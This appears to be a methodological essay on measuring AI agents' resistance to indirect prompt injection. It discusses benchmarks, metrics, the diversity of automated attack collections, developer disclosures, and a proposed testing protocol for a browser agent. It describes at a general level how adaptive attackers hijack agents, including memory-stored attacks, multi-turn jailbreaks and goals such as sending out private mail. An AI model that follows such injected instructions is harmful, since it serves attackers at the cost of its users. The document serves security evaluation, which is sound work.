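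Some of the tasks should be long, because short ones can't test attacks that build up over many steps. The evidence that length itself makes an agent easier to hijack is weak, though. In INFUSE, Nguyen and colleagues found that models that took more steps on unattacked tasks were hijacked more often (a correlation of about 0.50), but there was no such relation within a single model. They recommend reporting the task, harness and budget alongside the model's name.

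A test that ends with the session also misses attacks through memory. *Bad Memory* (2026) compares these attacks to cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run hostile code in a visitor's browser. In the "reflected" form, the code runs only when a victim makes a particular request. In the "stored" form, the site saves the code and serves it to later visitors. AgentDojo covers only the equivalent of the reflected form.

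The attacker's goals should include both harmful and harmless actions, because resistance to one kind is a poor guide to resistance to the other.

### Useful work

AgentDojo reports how often the agent finishes the user's task without an attack, how often it finishes the task under attack, and how often the attacker succeeds. An agent can do what both the user and the attacker want in the same run, so the last two figures can both be high.

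The most useful single figure is the share of attacked runs in which the agent finishes the user's task and does nothing for the attacker. Published results often give only enough information to calculate a range for this figure. If the agent finishes the task in a share U of runs and the attacker succeeds in a share A, the figure lies between U − A and the smaller of U and 1 − A. When the stronger search program attacked Qwen3.6 27B, the SecOPD defence had U = 92.5% and A = 30%, which gives a range of 62.5% to 70%. PIPETTE had U = 90% and A = 5%, which gives 85% to 90%, so it did better on this measure even though SecOPD had a slightly higher task completion rate.

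A detector can score well on security while preventing the agent from completing the user's tasks. In one AgentDojo test of a small Qwen model, PromptGuard cut the attack success rate from 46.19% to 0.24% by discarding every tool result it flagged, including the parts the user needed. The agent finished 16.19% of the user's tasks, about half as many as with no defence (31.90%). A test should therefore also include runs without attacks, and count false alarms and requests for approval.

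### Uncertainty and repetition

Tests with few scenarios should report confidence intervals. Gemini 4 Argon resisted Google's swarm in 66 of 100 scenarios, so its true resistance rate on comparable scenarios could plausibly be from 56% to 75%. Anthropic's system card prints the best score in each column in bold but warns that the bolding ignores the margin of error. Publishing intervals would help readers judge which differences could be due to chance.

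Testers also need to repeat the test after every update, since a newer model can be less robust. GPT-5.5 did worse than its predecessor on "Connectors", and Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's coding test. Safeguards also change between model releases. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes a suitable setup, in which a set of adaptive attacks runs continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini.

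### When thousands of attacks are the same attack

When a developer reports testing its agent against thousands of successful attacks, many of them could be the same attack in different words. Zorz (November 2026) reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that, in the study *PIPETTE*, agents trained on a larger collection of attacks were easier to hijack than agents trained on a smaller one.

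He and colleagues compared two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three kinds of attack that neither had encountered. They repeated this with a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a second training method. The table gives the success rate of the most successful attack on the 40 test cases.

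| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's larger collection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation of safe runs | 15.0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation of safe runs | 15.0% | 12.5% |

Training on the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but two of those differences were only one or two cases out of 40. Only the top row shows a large gap, 19 cases against 11, and chance would produce a gap that size about one time in ten. We can safely conclude only that training on more attacks didn't reliably help. The study compares two trained models, so it doesn't show that training on the larger collection was worse than no training.

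The evidence that the collections were repetitive is better. He and colleagues measured it in three steps:

1. A language model read each successful attack and described how it diverted the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers.
2. A statistical method reduced these descriptions to a short list of recurring strategies.
3. Another model graded how fully the strategies on the list explained a set of attacks from elsewhere, on a scale from 0 to 1.

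If an attacker keeps finding new strategies, this score should keep rising. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama, and PISmith's stopped improving after the first two of nine rounds. Both tools have a mechanism meant to encourage variety, but it measures differences in wording rather than strategy. The RL-Hammer paper reports that the tool could satisfy this mechanism by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

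PIPETTE gives the attacker an extra reward when a successful attack uses a strategy that isn't yet on the list. Its coverage scores reached about 0.60 and 0.77, and models trained on its attacks had the lowest worst-case rates in all four comparisons, between 2.5% and 20%. PIPETTE also collected more attacks than either other tool, so a large collection does no harm if it is varied. The collections also differed in size and sampling, so variety may not explain the whole improvement. The scores depend on the judgement of language models, which described the strategies and graded the coverage.

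A test can also contain many attacks but few strategies. A tester can estimate the effective number of strategies as 1 / Σsᵢ², where sᵢ is the share of attacks that use strategy i. Suppose 900 of 1,000 attacks use one strategy and ten others account for 10 attacks each. The effective number is about 1.2, and a model that had learned to resist only the most common strategy would still block 90% of the attacks. Testers need an agreed list of strategies to sort attacks this way. *SoK* (2026) offers one candidate, PIAtlas, a taxonomy of injection techniques that also covers 35 techniques from an earlier study of human red-teamers.

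### What developers publish

In spring 2026, VentureBeat compared the disclosures of four developers and found that no two matched. Anthropic gave attack success rates for four kinds of agent. OpenAI gave a single score, for "Connectors". Google claimed better resistance but gave no number. Meta reported that its LlamaFirewall detectors cut attack success on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.75%. OpenAI and Google have published more since then.

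| Developer | Published tests of indirect injection | Kind of attack | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Coding, computer use, browser, Gray Swan benchmark | Fixed and adaptive | On and off, except on the Gray Swan benchmark |
| OpenAI | GPT-Red tests, Gray Swan benchmark | Fixed and adaptive | Some on in the Gray Swan test, not specified |
| Google | Swarm study, Gray Swan attacks | Fixed and adaptive | Off in the main swarm study, on in one small test |
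| Meta | LlamaFirewall on AgentDojo | Fixed | Detectors on and off |
| xAI | No comparable current figures appear to be public | – | – |

Anthropic's disclosure remains the most useful to a buyer because it shows what the safeguards add in several settings. But it has gaps, such as leaving out task completion rates for the injection tests. Earlier Anthropic cards included a live bounty, in which outsiders attacked the newest model directly. Anthropic was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 when it published the card.

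Google's swarm study is the most candid about a developer's own flagship, since it reports that Argon failed in 34% of scenarios. Gray Swan's attacks succeed against recent Gemini models less than 1% of the time. A company that published only the lower figure would mislead its customers, even though the figure is true. Google also describes how people inside and outside the company look for new attacks on Workspace, its office suite, but this description can't replace a measured rate.

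For Meta's Muse Spark and xAI's Grok, the published attack rates come mostly from competitors, academics and security companies.

### Who should test?

Developers can test a model before release, switch each safeguard on and off, and give the attacker access to the model's hidden reasoning. Outsiders can't do all of this without the developers' help. But developers also choose which tests to run and which results to publish.

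The choice of test can change which model looks safest, as results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family show. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests with GPT-Red, indirect attacks succeeded at average rates of 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Luna, the cheapest, looked slightly safer than the other two. Gray Swan's benchmark ranks the three in the opposite order, with attacks succeeding within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. The GPT-Red differences are small and could be noise, but a buyer who had only OpenAI's figures would have no reason to avoid Luna.

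Independent testers can also run tests that a developer left out. VentureBeat reports that Promptfoo, a testing company, raised the jailbreak success rate on GPT-5.2 from 4.3% to 78.5% by continuing its attacks over several turns. OpenAI's system card for that model had no equivalent figure.

Contractors such as Gray Swan have skilled attackers and can run the same test on every developer's model, but they sell services to the companies they rank. They can reduce this conflict of interest, but not remove it, by publishing their method in advance and paying for the comparison themselves.

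The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation don't sell products or have developers as customers. Both helped build the Gray Swan benchmark that Anthropic now uses, but Anthropic ran the Claude models on it itself and says it also helped select the attacks. A government institute could do more good by keeping a secret set of scenarios and testing every major agent on it after each release. It would need the developers' cooperation to test with safeguards off, and enough staff to keep writing new scenarios.

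The most credible arrangement would combine all of these. Developers would publish paired results from their own adaptive tests, a contractor would run a common test across companies, and an institute would check a sample of both with scenarios nobody else has seen.

### Publishing the attacks

Scientists normally release enough material for others to repeat an experiment, but material from prompt injection research may work on products that people are using. Kurakin and colleagues could reproduce only one open-source attacker, and it was weak. They write that researchers have withheld almost all adaptive attackers for fear of misuse, so others cannot run them on the next frontier model.

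Keeping attacks secret also protects the test, because developers can train on any attack that becomes public. But readers then can't tell whether the defence was strong or the attack was weak. A tester who reports no successes may have used a poor search program or misconfigured a good one.

A positive control can solve much of this problem. The tester runs the secret attacker on an open-weight model and publishes the success rate. Argon's swarm, for instance, succeeded in 99% of scenarios against GLM-5.3. If the same attacker then fails against a commercial agent, that is evidence that the agent is robust. Testers can safely release the user tasks from past rounds, the scoring program and the exact settings, while sharing the attack texts only with the affected developers and approved researchers. They could release old attacks once those no longer work on current products.

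### A protocol for one browser agent

Suppose a company sells an agent that reads web pages and webmail, fills in forms and makes purchases. The company runs a probe by default and recommends adding an action classifier. An independent tester could test the agent as follows.

The tester runs the agent in three configurations: as a bare model, with the probe alone, and with the full recommended safeguards. The tester keeps the browser, system prompt, thinking setting and permissions the same across all three and reports them with the results. A simulated user approves every request for confirmation, and the tester records which attacks needed that approval.

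**Scenarios.** The test uses 300 new user tasks, drawn in fixed proportions from the kinds of work customers do. A third take at least 100 tool calls. In 60, the agent reads the attacker's text in one session and can act on it in a later one. For each task, the attacker has one harmful goal, such as sending out private mail, and one harmless but unauthorised goal, such as changing a display setting.

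The attacker is a current frontier model that knows which safeguards are on and starts a new search against each configuration. It may run up to 150 complete jobs for each combination of task, goal and configuration. That allows at most 270,000 jobs (300 tasks × two goals × three configurations × 150 attempts), but the search stops on a task as soon as an attack succeeds. The tester sorts the attacks by strategy and reports the effective number of strategies. As a positive control, the same attacker must succeed in at least 80% of the tasks against a named open-weight model.

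**Outcomes.** A program checks what the agent did, and people review every attack that appears to have succeeded and a sample of the rest. The tester records whether the agent ignored the attack, began to follow it or completed it, and whether it finished the user's task. The tester also runs each task five times without an attack in every configuration. At 100 tool results a run, that gives 150,000 harmless results per configuration, enough to measure a false alarm rate as low as one in 10,000.

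The next table lists possible results for the full safeguards. Limits are at 95% confidence, and "comparable" means tasks of the kinds sampled.

| Result | Claim it would license |
|---|---|
| No harmful goal achieved in 300 tasks | This attacker, with 150 attempts, succeeds in fewer than 1.0% of comparable tasks |
| Harmful goal achieved in 6 tasks | It succeeds in 0.7% to 4.3% of comparable tasks |
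| Harmful goal achieved in 45 tasks | It succeeds in 11% to 20%, so the agent is unsafe wherever an attacker can keep trying |
| No harmful goals achieved, but 60 harmless ones | The agent resists openly harmful instructions, but strangers can still steer it in 16% to 25% of comparable tasks |
| No goals achieved, but the agent finishes 50% of tasks under attack and 85% without | The agent resists hijacking, but an attacker can stop about two fifths of its work |
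| No goals achieved, and the positive control failed | None, because the attacker may simply have been weak |

Claims about part of the test are weaker because they rest on fewer tasks. If no attack succeeds in the 60 tasks that involve memory, the upper limit on the attack success rate for those tasks is 4.9%, compared with 1.0% for the whole test. No result would justify calling an agent immune. A company building its own agent on the API can rely only on the bare-model result, and only if its harness is similar to the one tested.

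Human red-teamers should then spend a week on the 50 tasks where the program came closest to succeeding. Their success rate wouldn't be an estimate for ordinary work, because the tester picked those tasks for the agent's weakness on them. But even one reliable attack would give the company something to fix before release.

The claims no longer apply once the company changes the model or the safeguards. The tester then repeats the protocol with new tasks and a current attacker, and separately reruns the old attacks to check for regressions. A test of this size would have about a 70% chance of detecting a rise in the true attack success rate from 2% to 6%, but would probably miss a rise from 2% to 3%.
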